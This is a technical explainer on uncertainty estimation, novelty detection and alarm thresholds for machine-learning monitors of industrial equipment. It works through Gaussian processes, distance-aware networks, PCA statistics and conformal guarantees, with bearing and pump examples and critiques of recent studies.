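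Ensembles can be overconfident where they have no training data. *Quantifying Out-of-Training Uncertainty of Neural-Network based Turbulence Closures* (2025) compared five methods on inputs outside the training range. An exact Gaussian process represented the uncertainty best and a deep ensemble came second, but the ensemble was overconfident just beyond the edge of the data, where a plant would be when its load first moved outside the familiar range. *Comparative study of ensemble-based uncertainty quantification methods for neural network interatomic potentials* (2025) suggests that very far from the data, the members may have too little information to produce different predictions, so their spread collapses. *Position* (2025) shows with synthetic data that members sharing a systematic error can all make nearly the same wrong prediction.

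### A wide interval that isn't safe

A Gaussian process does widen away from its data. It treats the unknown curve as random and starts with two choices by the engineer. The prior mean *m(x)* is the expected temperature at load *x* before any readings, and the kernel states how strongly the temperatures at two loads are related. The squared-exponential kernel is

k(x, x′) = s² · exp[−(x − x′)² / (2ℓ²)]

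where *s* is the prior standard deviation and *ℓ*, the length scale, sets how quickly the relation fades with distance. After one noiseless reading *y₁* at load *x₁*, the forecast at load *x* is

mean = m(x) + w · [y₁ − m(x₁)]

variance = s² · (1 − w²)

with *w* = exp[−(x − x₁)² / (2ℓ²)]. Close to the reading, *w* is near 1 and the variance near zero. Far away, *w* falls to zero, and the forecast returns to the prior mean and the prior standard deviation.

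In an invented example, a model of bearing temperature has a prior mean of 60 °C at every load, a prior standard deviation of 10 °C and a length scale of 10 points of load. The only reading is 85 °C at 80% load. At full load, that reading has a weight of *w* = e⁻² ≈ 0.135, so the forecast is 60 + 0.135 × 25 ≈ 63.4 °C. The standard deviation is 9.9 °C, almost the full prior value, and the 95% interval runs from about 44 to 83 °C.

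The upper limit is therefore below a temperature the bearing has already reached at lower load. The model gives only a 1.5% chance that the bearing will exceed 85 °C at full load. If the turbine trips at 90 °C, the stated chance of a trip is 0.4%, and an operator would reasonably go ahead.

The problem is the prior mean, which assumes that, on average, load has no effect on temperature. Doubling the prior standard deviation would raise the upper limit to 102 °C, but it would also drop the lower limit to 25 °C and leave the interval centred on 63 °C.

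Friction produces more heat at higher load, so the engineer could instead use a rising mean, such as *m(x)* = 20 + 0.75*x*. This gives 80 °C at 80% load, 5 degrees below the reading, and 95 °C at full load. The forecast becomes 95 + 0.135 × 5 ≈ 95.7 °C, with an interval from 76 to 115 °C. The chance of exceeding the trip limit is now 72%.

The standard deviation is 9.9 °C in both versions. With the kernel fixed, it depends only on where the readings are, so it does not show whether the mean function is wrong. If a second cooling fan starts at 90% load, the rising mean will also be wrong, but the interval will be no wider.

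Work on real data supports focusing on the mean. In *Nuclear-physics-guided Gaussian Processes* (2026), models with a constant mean returned to that constant outside the training range and deviated significantly from the data, while models with a physics-based mean followed the trend reasonably well. In *On Integrating Prior Knowledge into Gaussian Processes for Prognostic Health Monitoring*, Pfingstl and Zimmermann (2022) derived both the mean and the kernel from records of earlier structures, for problems such as crack growth. They report significantly better accuracy and forecasting significantly further ahead. A fleet operator could do the same with records from older machines, as long as the new machine degrades in a similar way.

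An engineer can also constrain the model. A monotonic constraint on the bearing would rule out any curve on which temperature falls as load rises, with air temperature and cooling unchanged. At full load, this excludes everything below 85 °C. It sets no upper limit, so predictions above 85 °C still depend on the mean and the kernel. *Physics-Informed Gaussian Process Regression for the Constitutive Modeling of Concrete* (2026) similarly builds principles of mechanics into a Gaussian process, so that its predictions of when concrete fails stay physically consistent.

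Neural networks are usually trained to minimise the prediction error plus a penalty for breaking a physical rule. Training can apply the penalty at loads with no readings, because checking the rule requires only the network's output. But the network may still break the rule where the penalty was never applied, or where breaking it slightly improves the fit.

### Networks that measure distance

A monitor with dozens of sensors needs a sensible measure of how far an input is from the training data. A Gaussian process applied directly to many raw signals tends to generalise poorly. A neural network can condense the signals first, but it may map very different inputs to almost the same internal values. When this happens, which is known as feature collapse, later stages of the model may treat an unfamiliar input as familiar.

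Liu, Padhy and colleagues (2022), in *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness*, address this with the spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process (SNGP), which makes two changes to a network. Spectral normalisation limits how much each layer's weights can stretch a distance, and a Gaussian process replaces the output layer. In a network whose layers add a correction to their own input, if each correction stretches distances by a factor of at most *α* < 1, then after *n* layers

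(1 − α)ⁿ · ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖ ≤ (1 + α)ⁿ · ‖x − x′‖

where *h(x)* is the internal representation of input *x*. The lower bound prevents complete collapse, but it can be loose. With six layers and *α* = 0.5, two inputs one unit apart may end up anywhere from 0.016 to 11.4 units apart. SNGP needs only one pass through the network. According to *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (2020), the paper that introduced it, the variance calculation adds little to the running time.

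Liu and colleagues also show that a classifier should give every class the same probability far from its data, if it is judged by common proper scores and the outcome there may be the worst possible one. With two classes, "healthy" and "faulty", the predicted chance of a fault is then 50%, compared with about 2% for a network that reverts to the class mix of the weld data. With one healthy class and three fault types, it rises to 75% only because the engineer defined more fault types. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the rule is conservative and assumes an adversarial world. Under this rule, a plant that inspects any machine with a fault probability above 5% would inspect every unfamiliar machine.

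Razzaq and Zhao (2026) applied these ideas to bearings in *Developing Distance-Aware Physics-Constrained Probabilistic Frameworks for Industrial Prognostics*, first released in December 2025. They built two models, one with a Gaussian-process output and one with an evidential output, both with spectral normalisation. A physics penalty compares the predicted rate of degradation with equations for fatigue, wear and lubrication. They trained the models on four PRONOSTIA bearings at a single speed and load.

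The measure of distance awareness was the correlation between each test input's distance from the training data and the model's estimated uncertainty. A value of 1 would mean uncertainty rises in exact proportion to distance.

| Model | Test bearing | Mean squared error | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian-process version | PRONOSTIA | 0.0116 | 0.41 |
| The same, without physics | PRONOSTIA | 0.9223 | 0.34 |
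| Evidential version | PRONOSTIA | 0.0016 | 0.47 |
| The same, without physics | PRONOSTIA | 0.0565 | 0.05 |
| Ensemble of 30 networks | PRONOSTIA | 0.0012 | not reported |
| Gaussian-process version | XJTU-SY | 0.0319 | 0.34 |
| Evidential version | HUST | 0.0019 | 0.12 |

The physics made the largest difference, cutting the squared error by a factor of about 80 in one version and 35 in the other. The evidence for distance awareness is weaker. A correlation of 0.47 means distance accounts for less than a quarter of the variation in stated uncertainty, and for about 1% on the HUST bearing. The ensemble's squared error was slightly lower than the evidential version's and about a tenth of the Gaussian-process version's. Razzaq and Zhao list the ensemble as having no distance awareness and give no correlation for it, although they could have calculated one from its spread.

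The test was also mild, because the PRONOSTIA bearing they call out-of-distribution ran at the same speed and load as the training bearings. Each result in the table comes from one bearing, and they did not measure coverage. When they distorted the inputs, the intervals barely widened, even at the largest distortion. They count this as robustness, but an operator who relies on the interval as a warning would want it to widen.

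### Erring on the safe side

For remaining life, the safe side is early. NASA's engine data (C-MAPSS) come with a score that reflects this. With *d* as the forecast life minus the actual life, PHM Challenge (2008), the contest that popularised it, gave the formula as

score = exp(d/10) − 1 if the forecast is late (d > 0)

score = exp(−d/13) − 1 if it is early (d < 0)

One score used on the CMAPSS dataset penalizes late failure forecasts more than early ones, because, as NASA's *Prognostics Data Challenge* page explains, it's better to predict a failure too soon than too late. Lower scores are better, and a forecast that is 20 cycles late adds about 6.4 to the score, while one that is 20 cycles early adds about 3.7. Ramasso and Saxena, in *Review and Analysis of Algorithmic Approaches Developed for Prognostics on CMAPSS Dataset*, found the score in 10 of the 40 publications they reviewed,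 and *FedCMAPSS* (2026) still describes it as standard.

The best safety margin under this score grows with uncertainty. If an engine's remaining life follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10 cycles, the best single forecast is about 2 cycles below the mean. The best margin rises to about 6 cycles for a standard deviation of 20, and about 12 for a standard deviation of 30. A model that understates its uncertainty on an unfamiliar engine will therefore leave too small a margin.

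The score grows exponentially with the error and is summed over engines, so a single engine can decide a ranking. One forecast that is 100 cycles late adds about 22,000 to the score, about as much as 3,400 forecasts that are 20 cycles late. The divisors 10 and 13 also aren't based on any plant's costs. A planner who knows what a failure and a planned repair cost should use those costs with the full distribution.

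### How a wide interval can silence an alarm

In fault detection, a wider interval can be dangerous because it can hide faults. Many monitors raise an alarm when the residual exceeds a multiple of the model's standard deviation. If that standard deviation includes epistemic uncertainty, the threshold rises where the model has little or no data.

The bearing with the rising mean shows how fast this happens. Suppose the 85 °C reading averages so many measurements that its noise is negligible, while single new readings have a standard deviation of 2 °C. The alarm threshold is three times the total standard deviation.

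| Load | Predicted temperature | Total standard deviation | Residual needed for an alarm | Bearing 20 °C above prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 85.0 °C | 2.0 °C | 6.0 °C | alarm |
| 85% | 88.2 °C | 5.1 °C | 15.3 °C | alarm |
| 90% | 90.5 °C | 8.2 °C | 24.6 °C | no alarm |
| 100% | 95.7 °C | 10.1 °C | 30.3 °C | no alarm |

At full load, when the machine is under the most stress, the bearing would have to reach 126 °C before the monitor reacted. A fault can also raise its own alarm threshold. If a failing bearing heats the oil, and oil temperature is one of the model's inputs, the input becomes less like the training data and the permitted residual grows.

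Keeping the threshold at 6 °C doesn't solve the problem, because about 28% of healthy bearings would exceed it at full load if the model's uncertainty estimate is right. An operator can't use a single threshold to determine both whether the bearing is abnormal and whether the model has any basis for judging it.

It's better to base the fault threshold on the noise and give epistemic uncertainty its own alarm. With a limit of 5 °C on the epistemic standard deviation, the monitor would work normally up to about 85% load. Above that, it would raise an out-of-distribution alarm, mark the fault status as unknown and keep showing the residual. The fixed temperature limit would stay active. Mohammadi and colleagues' system instead ignores the residual when it reports "out of range", which made it miss more faults. An operator who never sees that report could take the lack of a fault alarm as evidence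 that the machine is healthy.

Kang and colleagues trained networks to predict a reward of +1 for a correct class, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining, so answering has a positive expected reward only when the chance of being right is above 80%. With ten equally common classes, a blind guess averages −3.5, so a network that reverts to its best constant forecast will abstain. This worked well in their tests on unfamiliar images and text, but it fails whenever the network doesn't revert. A monitor can instead check the inputs with a separate novelty detector, which doesn't depend on how the forecasting model behaves on unfamiliar inputs.

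## How can a monitor recognise unfamiliar sensor data?

A novelty detector compares a new reading, or a short window of readings, with the training data and scores how unfamiliar it is. If the score passes a cut-off, the monitor raises an out-of-distribution alarm. Detectors differ mainly in how they measure unfamiliarity, and each gives a low score to some inputs that an engineer would want to check. Because a detector scores each reading or window separately, it can miss a slow drift unless the software also accumulates evidence over time.

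### Two normal readings that don't belong together

Suppose a pump has a temperature sensor on the bearing at each end. In healthy operation both sensors average 60 °C with a standard deviation of 4 °C, and they rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.95. One day they read 66 °C and 54 °C. Each reading is only 1.5 standard deviations from its average, so an alarm that monitored either sensor alone would not go off. But the two readings differ by 12 °C, and in healthy operation that difference has a standard deviation of only 1.3 °C.

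The Mahalanobis distance *D* takes such relations into account:

D² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

Here *x* is the set of readings, *μ* is their healthy average and *Σ* is the covariance matrix, which records how much each sensor varies and how the sensors vary together. The pump's *D*² is 90. It would have been 2.3 if both bearings had read 66 °C. If healthy readings are normally distributed, only 1% of healthy pairs have a *D*² above 9.2.

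Process engineers usually split this distance into two parts. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions in which healthy readings vary most, and the engineer keeps the first *k* of them. Hotelling's T² measures how far a reading lies from the average along those directions, and the Q statistic measures what they leave unexplained:

T² = Σᵢ tᵢ² / λᵢ  (over the *k* components kept)

Q = Σⱼ (zⱼ − ẑⱼ)²  (over all sensors)

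where *tᵢ* is the reading's position along component *i*, *λᵢ* is the variance of healthy readings along it, *zⱼ* is the reading of sensor *j* in standard deviations from its average, and *ẑⱼ* is the same value rebuilt from the *k* components. The pump's main component is both temperatures moving together, with a variance of 1.95. Keeping only that one gives these results:

| Bearing temperatures | T² (1% of healthy readings exceed 6.6) | Q (1% exceed 0.33) |
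|---|---|---|
| 66 °C and 66 °C | 2.3 | 0 |
| 66 °C and 54 °C | 0 | 4.5 |
| 76 °C and 76 °C | 16.4 | 0 |

A high Q means the usual relation between the sensors no longer holds, as would happen with a bad sensor or one failing bearing. A high T² with a low Q means the relation holds but the pump is hotter than usual, perhaps because of a heatwave. This pattern is only a hint about the cause, because a fault that heats both bearings equally would look the same.

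Both statistics treat healthy data as a single elliptical cloud. If a pump has run only at 40% and 100% load, for equal lengths of time, its average load is 70%, so a reading at 70% can score close to zero even though the pump has never run there. They can also raise false alarms when several sensors measure nearly the same thing, because the covariance matrix then has almost no variance in some directions, and dividing by that tiny variance magnifies harmless noise.

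### Detectors for irregular data

A nearest-neighbour detector scores a reading by its distance to the closest training example, or to the *k*-th closest. It handles the pump with two load levels correctly, because a 70% load is far from every training example. But a single faulty reading left in the training data makes similar faults look familiar. The score also depends on how the engineer scales each sensor's readings.

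Distance also becomes less informative as sensors are added. With 100 independent sensors, each scaled to a standard deviation of 1, two healthy readings are typically about 14 units apart, give or take 1. If a fault moves one sensor by 4 standard deviations, the typical distance rises only from 14.1 to 14.7, which is within the normal variation. With two sensors, the same fault would more than double the typical distance.

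Density models estimate how often each combination of readings occurs and flag the rare ones. A mixture of several bell curves, for example, can give each operating regime its own curve. However, the combination with the highest density may be one that never occurs. With the same 100 sensors, the squared distance of a healthy set of readings from the average is about 100, and almost never below 60. If a software error replaces each sensor's reading with its average, the distance is zero and the density is at its maximum, so a detector that flags only low densities will miss the error.

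A one-class support vector machine draws a boundary around the training data. The engineer sets the largest share of training examples that may fall outside it, and a width that controls how closely the boundary follows the data. If the width is too small, the boundary encloses each example separately, and healthy readings between them raise alarms. If it is too large, the boundary also encloses gaps in the data, such as 70% load. With the usual kernel, the score levels off far from the data, so it can't show whether a reading is slightly or extremely unfamiliar.

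Autoencoders flag readings that they reconstruct poorly, but this method can fail. An autoencoder with only linear units, fully trained on squared error, reconstructs readings exactly as PCA does, so its reconstruction error is Q. If both pump bearings reached 220 °C, that error would still be zero because the two temperatures would have kept their usual relation. Nonlinear autoencoders can fail in the same way, and one with too little compression can copy its input. Measuring how unusual the compressed values are, as T² does for PCA, catches the 220 °C case.

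### Idaho's distance check for a reactor model

A nearest-neighbour score can also serve as a filter on another model's predictions. Chen, Bao and Dinh (2023), in *Dynamic Model Agnostic Reliability Evaluation of Machine-Learning Models*, published by Idaho National Laboratory, rate each prediction by the distance between the new sample and the nearest training sample:

R = exp(−2D),  D² = Σⱼ (xⱼ′ − xⱼ)² / βⱼ

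The relative reliability *R* is 1 when the sample matches a training sample exactly, and it falls towards zero with distance. *R* isn't the probability that the prediction is correct. The numbers *βⱼ* set how quickly *R* falls along each feature. The engineer chooses them by stating the distance from a training sample at which *R* should drop to 0.2, which makes *R* 0.45 at half that distance.

Chen and colleagues tested the filter on simulations of a sodium-cooled reactor in which one of two coolant pumps slows down. A neural network estimated the peak fuel temperature from the coolant temperature above the core and the total flow. The researchers counted an estimate within 10 °C as correct and set the filter to reject any with *R* below 0.5, a cut-off they call arbitrary. They deliberately made the network inaccurate so that the filter would have errors to detect.

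| Final speed of the slowing pump | Wrong estimates rejected | Correct estimates rejected | Accepted estimates that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52–100% of normal, as in training | 87% | 6% | 4.4% |
| 0–39% of normal, never in training | 90% | 36% | 5.5% |

The estimates that the filter accepted were almost as dependable in the new scenario as in the old one. But just over half of the estimates it rejected in the new scenario were correct. A better network would produce fewer wrong estimates, so an even larger share of the rejections would probably be unnecessary. The filter also accepted half of all estimates from the new scenario, probably because a pump that is slowing to a stop first passes through familiar speeds.

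The engineer can choose a setting that accepts fewer wrong estimates but rejects more correct ones, or the reverse. On the training data, one setting accepted no wrong estimates but rejected 10.5% of the correct ones. Another rejected no correct estimates, but 11.6% of those it accepted were wrong.

The test used only three features: the network's two inputs and the fuel temperature. Since plants generally can't measure the fuel temperature directly, in operation the filter would have to use the network's own estimate. Chen and colleagues have not tested the method with more features, and the distance problem described above would apply with dozens of sensors.

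### A transfer from rocketry

Basora, Demange-Chryst and colleagues put a novelty detector before fault diagnosis in their 2026 conference paper, *Uncertainty-Aware and Risk-Controlled Identification of Abnormal Parametric Changes*. The paper concerns electric valve actuators on a reusable space launcher, so using the method in a power station or waterworks would mean transferring it from another sector.

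Their software cuts each recording into the periods when the valve is moving, describes each period with 64 numbers, and uses PCA to reduce these to 11. An isolation forest scores each period. It splits the training data at randomly chosen values of randomly chosen features until each observation stands alone, and unusual observations need fewer splits. The recording gets the score of its most unusual period. The training data include known faults as well as healthy operation, so the isolation forest should reject only recordings that resemble neither. Recordings that pass go to a fault detector and then to a classifier, which lists the possible causes.

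The researchers set the cut-off to reject at most 10% of familiar recordings, and it rejected 5% and 4% of them in two test sets. It rejected 89% of the unfamiliar recordings on average, with a standard deviation of 17 percentage points between runs.

Each test set had only 27 of these unfamiliar recordings, which Basora and colleagues made by adding a constant to training signals and, in some cases, also flipping the signal or adding a slow trend. None represents a new operating regime. The paper reports a precision (the share of rejections that were justified) of 96%, which is hard to reconcile with its 4% false-alarm rate. The larger test set has about 1,600 familiar recordings after exclusions, so that rate means about 64 unjustified rejections. With at most 27 justified ones, precision would be below a third.

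Rejecting unfamiliar inputs doesn't help with faults whose signals look normal. Basora and colleagues left out two of the nine single-parameter faults, abnormal inductance and abnormal viscous friction, because their signals overlapped too much with normal ones. Doubling the number of features barely helped. They kept dry friction, but the detector missed 51% of those cases in one test set and 69% in the other.

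### Harmful and harmless shifts

A monitor that raises an alarm at every unfamiliar input will also react to changes that don't affect its accuracy. Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust a PFN*, give a formula that separates the two for a classifier:

Change in error rate = E[(r − 1) · ℓ]

The average runs over the old data, *r* is how much more often a case occurs now than before, and *ℓ* is 1 if the model gets the case wrong and 0 otherwise. Only changes in how often the model's mistakes occur affect the result. Suppose a fault classifier is wrong in half of all start-ups and never otherwise. If start-ups rise from 2% to 10% of readings, its error rate goes from 1% to 5%. If the plant instead runs at full load for half the time it used to run at part load, far more readings change, but the error rate stays at 1%.

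The difficulty is that nobody knows the correct answers for new data, so the monitor can't calculate *ℓ*. Nguyen and colleagues look for an indirect sign of harm in tabular foundation models. These are networks, pretrained on millions of artificial tables, that make predictions for a new table from labelled examples without further training. The method, called CALD, judges a batch of 128 cases in four steps:

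1. The model makes predictions for the new batch.
2. The software briefly retrains the model's output layers to contradict those predictions while still giving correct answers on a fixed set of familiar, labelled cases.
3. It measures the model's loss on the familiar cases. If the new batch is also familiar, the two aims conflict and the loss stays high. If the batch is very different, they interfere less and the loss falls.
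4. It compares this loss with the losses from 50 batches known to be familiar, and raises an alarm if the new loss is in the lowest 5%.

CALD therefore calibrates the loss expected on familiar data, and with it the false-alarm rate, but not the probability that the model's predictions are wrong. At most about 7% of familiar batches raise an alarm, provided the batches are exchangeable and the engineer fixes all settings in advance. For one signal recorded as ten-minute averages, that would allow up to 29 false alarms a year. The guarantee doesn't cover the main results below, because the researchers chose one setting using data they already knew was shifted.

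They tested CALD on 14 datasets of medical records, incomes, images, text and similar data, none of it from plant sensors. They counted a shift as harmful if accuracy fell by more than 4.8 percentage points. The table averages their results over the seven harmful and seven harmless shifts. TabPFN and TabICL are the two foundation models they used.

| Detector | Alarm rate on harmful shifts | Share of harmless shifts without an alarm |
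|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 64% | 13% |
| Nearest neighbours | 86% | 14% |
| Model's own confidence | 95% | 45% |
| CALD with TabPFN | 77% | 47% |
| CALD with TabICL | 95% | 57% |

The distance methods raised alarms for most harmless shifts. CALD with TabICL did better, but so did a check of the model's confidence, which requires no retraining. CALD's advantage over the confidence check came entirely from one dataset, on which the shift made the model more accurate. Without that dataset, CALD raised no alarm on 50% of harmless shifts, compared with 52% for the confidence check. For a plant, this suggests trying the simpler confidence check first, although ordinary networks can assign high confidence to wrong predictions on unfamiliar inputs.

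Nguyen and colleagues list the changes that are outside CALD's scope:

- pure label shift, in which the outcomes become more or less common, such as a rise in the share of faulty machines
- concept shift
- cases from a class absent from the training data, such as a new type of fault
- inputs that an attacker has altered
- engineering errors, which in a plant could include a wrong unit or swapped sensor channels

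### What inputs alone can't show

Concept shift is on that list for a reason that applies to every detector that uses only the inputs *x*. In a pure concept shift, *P(y | x)* changes and *P(x)* does not. Then:

1. *P*<sub>new</sub>(x) = *P*<sub>old</sub>(x), so any score *s(x)* has the same distribution before and after the shift.
2. The alarm depends only on *s(x)*, so *P*<sub>new</sub>(alarm) = *P*<sub>old</sub>(alarm).

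When the correct labels change but the inputs do not, the alarm rate stays at the false-alarm rate, however wrong the model has become. Nguyen and colleagues confirmed this by changing the labels in ten datasets while leaving the inputs alone. Accuracy fell by 52 to 98 percentage points, but on nine of the datasets CALD separated shifted batches from familiar ones no better than it had with no shift. In the remaining dataset, their sampling had slightly changed the inputs too.

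An engineer can get around this by measuring *y*. When the gearbox bearing in Letzgus's study ran hotter after a change of coolant, the measured bearing temperature revealed it, which load and air temperature alone would not have done. This works for temperatures because new readings arrive every ten minutes. A forecast of remaining life is harder to check because its *y*, the date of failure, is unknown until the equipment fails.

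Even when the inputs do change, theory limits how well we can guarantee a detector will work. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) extends a 2022 conference paper on when the task is learnable. The task is learnable if some algorithm trained only on familiar data gets arbitrarily close to the best possible detector as the amount of data grows, whichever of a given set of situations it faces.

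They prove that this is impossible if the set includes every situation, because familiar and unfamiliar data may overlap. For example, some healthy bearings and some bearings with an unknown fault might both run at 75 °C. The best cut-off then depends on how often the fault produces that temperature, and healthy data contain no information about that frequency. The launcher's friction faults are a practical example of this overlap.

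Fang and colleagues show that, even when familiar and unfamiliar data don't overlap, detectors built from standard fully connected networks can learn to tell them apart only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital sensors technically meet this condition, but ten sensors with 4,096 levels each have about 10³⁶ combinations, so no plant could record more than a tiny fraction of them.

Detection is learnable under some narrower conditions, for instance when unfamiliar images differ clearly from familiar ones in both content and style. Fang and colleagues conclude that no single detector will work everywhere and that different situations need different ones.

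*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) argues that the earlier theory is too pessimistic, since detectors work reasonably well in practice. It distinguishes uniform learnability, in which one amount of data is enough for every situation, from non-uniform learnability, in which the amount needed can vary. Several negative results become positive under the non-uniform definition, which is weaker. This is less reassuring for an engineer with a fixed record, because a detector that works with enough data may need more than the two years available.

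### Sensor, regime or machine?

A novelty score doesn't identify the cause of an alarm. An engineer can narrow down the possible causes with checks that rely more on the plant's layout and physics than on past data.

The simplest method is to compare the readings of two sensors on the same component. If two thermometers on one bearing have independent random errors with a standard deviation of 0.5 °C, the difference between their readings has a standard deviation of about 0.7 °C, so a gap of 3 °C almost certainly means that one is wrong. A third thermometer helps identify which one. If the three read 70, 71 and 78 °C, the last is probably the faulty one. This works only if the sensors fail independently, because three thermometers with the same calibration error will agree with each other even though all three are wrong.

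Physical balance checks work even in operating conditions that are new to the plant. In a water tank, inflow minus outflow must equal the rate at which the stored volume rises. If 100 m³ an hour flows in, the outlet meter shows 70 m³ an hour, and the stored volume rises by 20 m³ an hour, then 10 m³ an hour is missing. The outlet meter may be reading low or the tank may be leaking, and a second outlet meter can help to show which. Balance checks also catch groups of sensors that drift in different ways, but every measurement error contributes to the imbalance, so small leaks can stay hidden.

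Comparing machines across a fleet helps a monitor recognise new operating regimes. When a cold spell makes all the gearboxes in a wind farm run differently, the weather is the most likely cause. An engineer can remove such shared changes by subtracting the median residual of neighbouring turbines from each turbine's own. This also hides any defect the turbines share, such as a bad batch of bearings or a faulty software update.

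| Check | Sensor fault | New operating regime | Machine fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second sensor on the same component | Readings disagree | Readings agree | Readings agree |
| Physical balance that includes the sensor | Fails | Holds | Holds, unless something is leaking or escaping |
| Similar machines nearby | Only this one changes | All change together | Only this one changes |

The new coolant in Letzgus's gearbox doesn't fit neatly into the table. It affected a single healthy turbine, so all three checks could have given the same results as they would for a machine fault. An entry in the maintenance log explained the change.

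## How is an alarm threshold set, and what does it guarantee?

Engineers usually choose a detector's alarm threshold by hand, according to *Physics-Constrained Digital Twins for Sensor Integrity in Urban Pedestrian Flow* (2026). If they have labelled faults, they can pick the threshold that best separates faults from healthy data in a test set. But this doesn't guarantee similar results once the plant uses that threshold, as Estievenart, Patra and Ben Taieb (2025) explain in *Risk-Based Thresholding for Reliable Anomaly Detection in Concentrated Solar Power Plants*. Most plants also have too few faults to choose a threshold this way.

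### Thresholds from healthy data

Four methods set the threshold using only scores from healthy readings. In the table, *α* is the intended false-alarm rate per healthy reading and *n* is the number of scores.

| Method | Threshold | Main assumption | Lowest rate it can set with 1,000 scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-sigma limit | Average plus three standard deviations | Scores follow a normal distribution | Fixed at about 0.13% |
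| Empirical quantile | Score that a share *α* of the data exceeded | New scores resemble the old ones | About 0.1% |
| Extreme-value fit | Extrapolated from the highest scores | Independent scores, unchanging distribution | Any, with growing error |
| Conformal threshold | The ⌈(1 − *α*)(*n* + 1)⌉-th smallest score | Exchangeability | About 0.1% |

Three-sigma limits come from the control charts that Walter Shewhart developed in the 1920s. *Distribution-Free Process Monitoring with Conformal Prediction* (Burger, 2025) notes that industrial data are often skewed or have several peaks, which makes these limits unreliable. Squared distances, for example, are never negative and have a long upper tail. If healthy scores follow an exponential distribution, 1.8% of them exceed the three-sigma limit, about 14 times the share expected under a normal distribution.

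An empirical quantile avoids this problem but can't extrapolate beyond the data. With 1,000 scores, the threshold for a false-alarm rate of one in a million is the highest score so far. A new healthy reading has about a one-in-1,000 chance of exceeding it.

Siffer, Fouque and colleagues (2017), in *Anomaly Detection in Streams with Extreme Value Theory*, extrapolate further. For most common distributions, the amounts by which scores exceed a high level *t* roughly follow a generalised Pareto distribution, which has a scale *σ* and a shape *γ*. The researchers set *t* at the 98th percentile, fit the distribution to the scores above it, and compute

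threshold ≈ t + (σ/γ) · [(α·n/Nₜ)^(−γ) − 1]

where *Nₜ* is the number of scores above *t*. Suppose 200 of 10,000 residuals exceed 4 °C, *σ* is 0.8 °C and the engineer wants one false alarm per million readings. The threshold is 9.0 °C if *γ* is −0.1, 11.9 °C if it is close to zero, and 17.5 °C if it is 0.1. With 200 values, the estimate of *γ* has a standard error of about 0.07, so the data can hardly tell these cases apart.

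In tests on simulated normal data, Siffer and colleagues' thresholds came close to the correct value and got closer as more data arrived. But those tests used a rate of one in 1,000 and up to 15,000 values, so they didn't require much extrapolation.

The conformal threshold is almost the same as the empirical quantile when there are many scores, but the difference matters when there are few. With 999 scores and *α* = 1%, the conformal threshold is the 990th smallest score. With 50 scores, the formula gives the 51st smallest, which doesn't exist, so the monitor never raises an alarm. An engineer who used the highest of the 50 scores instead would get a false-alarm rate of about 2% on average.

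### Why the conformal false-alarm rate holds

The same rule can be written with a conformal p-value, the share of scores at least as extreme as the new one:

p = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as large as the new one) / (n + 1)

The monitor raises an alarm when *p* ≤ *α*. If four of 999 calibration scores are at least as large as the new score, *p* is 5/1,000, or 0.5%, which triggers an alarm at *α* = 1%.

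For healthy equipment, the false-alarm rate follows from exchangeability:

1. The new score and the *n* calibration scores are equally likely to come in any order.
2. If there are no ties, the new score therefore has a probability of *k*/(*n* + 1) of being among the *k* largest.
3. The monitor raises an alarm only if the new score is among the *k* largest, where *k* is *α*(*n* + 1) rounded down.
4. The probability of a false alarm is therefore *k*/(*n* + 1), which is at most *α*.

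Ties can only increase *p*, so they don't raise the false-alarm rate.

The proof makes no assumption about the model or the shape of the distribution. But Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach (2026) stress in *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* that the engineer must finish training the model before calibration and use separate data for each. A model usually fits its training data better than new data, so calibrating on the training data would set the threshold too low.

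### Limits of the guarantee

A low false-alarm rate doesn't mean the monitor detects faults. A program that gives every reading a random score also satisfies the guarantee. At *α* = 1%, it would raise an alarm on 1% of healthy readings and 1% of faulty ones.

Mei, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Prediction Set in Fault Detection with Risk Guarantees via Significance Tests*, report a similar result for bearings. They trained five networks to recognise four conditions, one healthy and three faulty, and tested them on a different data set. Accuracy was only 24% to 36%, compared with 25% for guessing. Conformal sets still reached the intended 90% coverage, but only by listing an average of 3.0 to 3.8 of the four conditions.

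Mei and colleagues also claim that their false-alarm rate is at most *α*, but this doesn't follow from coverage. Their software reports a fault whenever the set contains any faulty condition, even if it also contains the healthy one. So any set with two or more conditions produces a fault report, and most of their sets must have been that large.

The guarantee is also an average over operating states. If start-ups make up 10% of a pump's readings and *α* is 1%, all the false alarms could occur during start-ups. The false alarm rate would then be 10% during start-ups and zero in steady running, where the threshold may be too high to catch faults. Estievenart and colleagues describe this problem in solar plants that heat molten salt, where a cool receiver is normal during preheating but may indicate a failure during power generation. A separate threshold for each state would help, but each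 one needs enough calibration data from that state.

Nor does the guarantee hold for every calibration set. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, explain that it averages over all the sets an engineer might have collected, while a plant usually has just one. If the scores are independent, the actual false-alarm rate for a given set follows a known distribution:

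false-alarm rate ~ Beta(k, n + 1 − k)

with *k* as in the proof. For 999 scores and *α* = 1%, the average is 1%, but about 7% of calibration sets give a rate above 1.5%.

Bates and colleagues offer a correction that makes the p-values valid for at least a chosen share of calibration sets, such as 90%. With 1,000 scores, the correction at that level raises a p-value of 0.025 to about 0.038 and the smallest possible p-value from 0.001 to about 0.0046. The monitor then needs stronger evidence to raise an alarm, so it will miss more faults.

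Estievenart and colleagues aim for a similar guarantee with two thresholds. Images that score below the lower one count as normal, those above the upper one count as abnormal, and those in between go to an expert. Their software tests many pairs of thresholds on labelled images and keeps the pairs that pass a statistical test of the error rate. It then picks the one with the lowest sum of missed faults, false alarms and referrals. Such tests normally assume independent observations, but the camera takes an image every one to five minutes, and the researchers describe the images as dependent.

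### False alarms per day and per year

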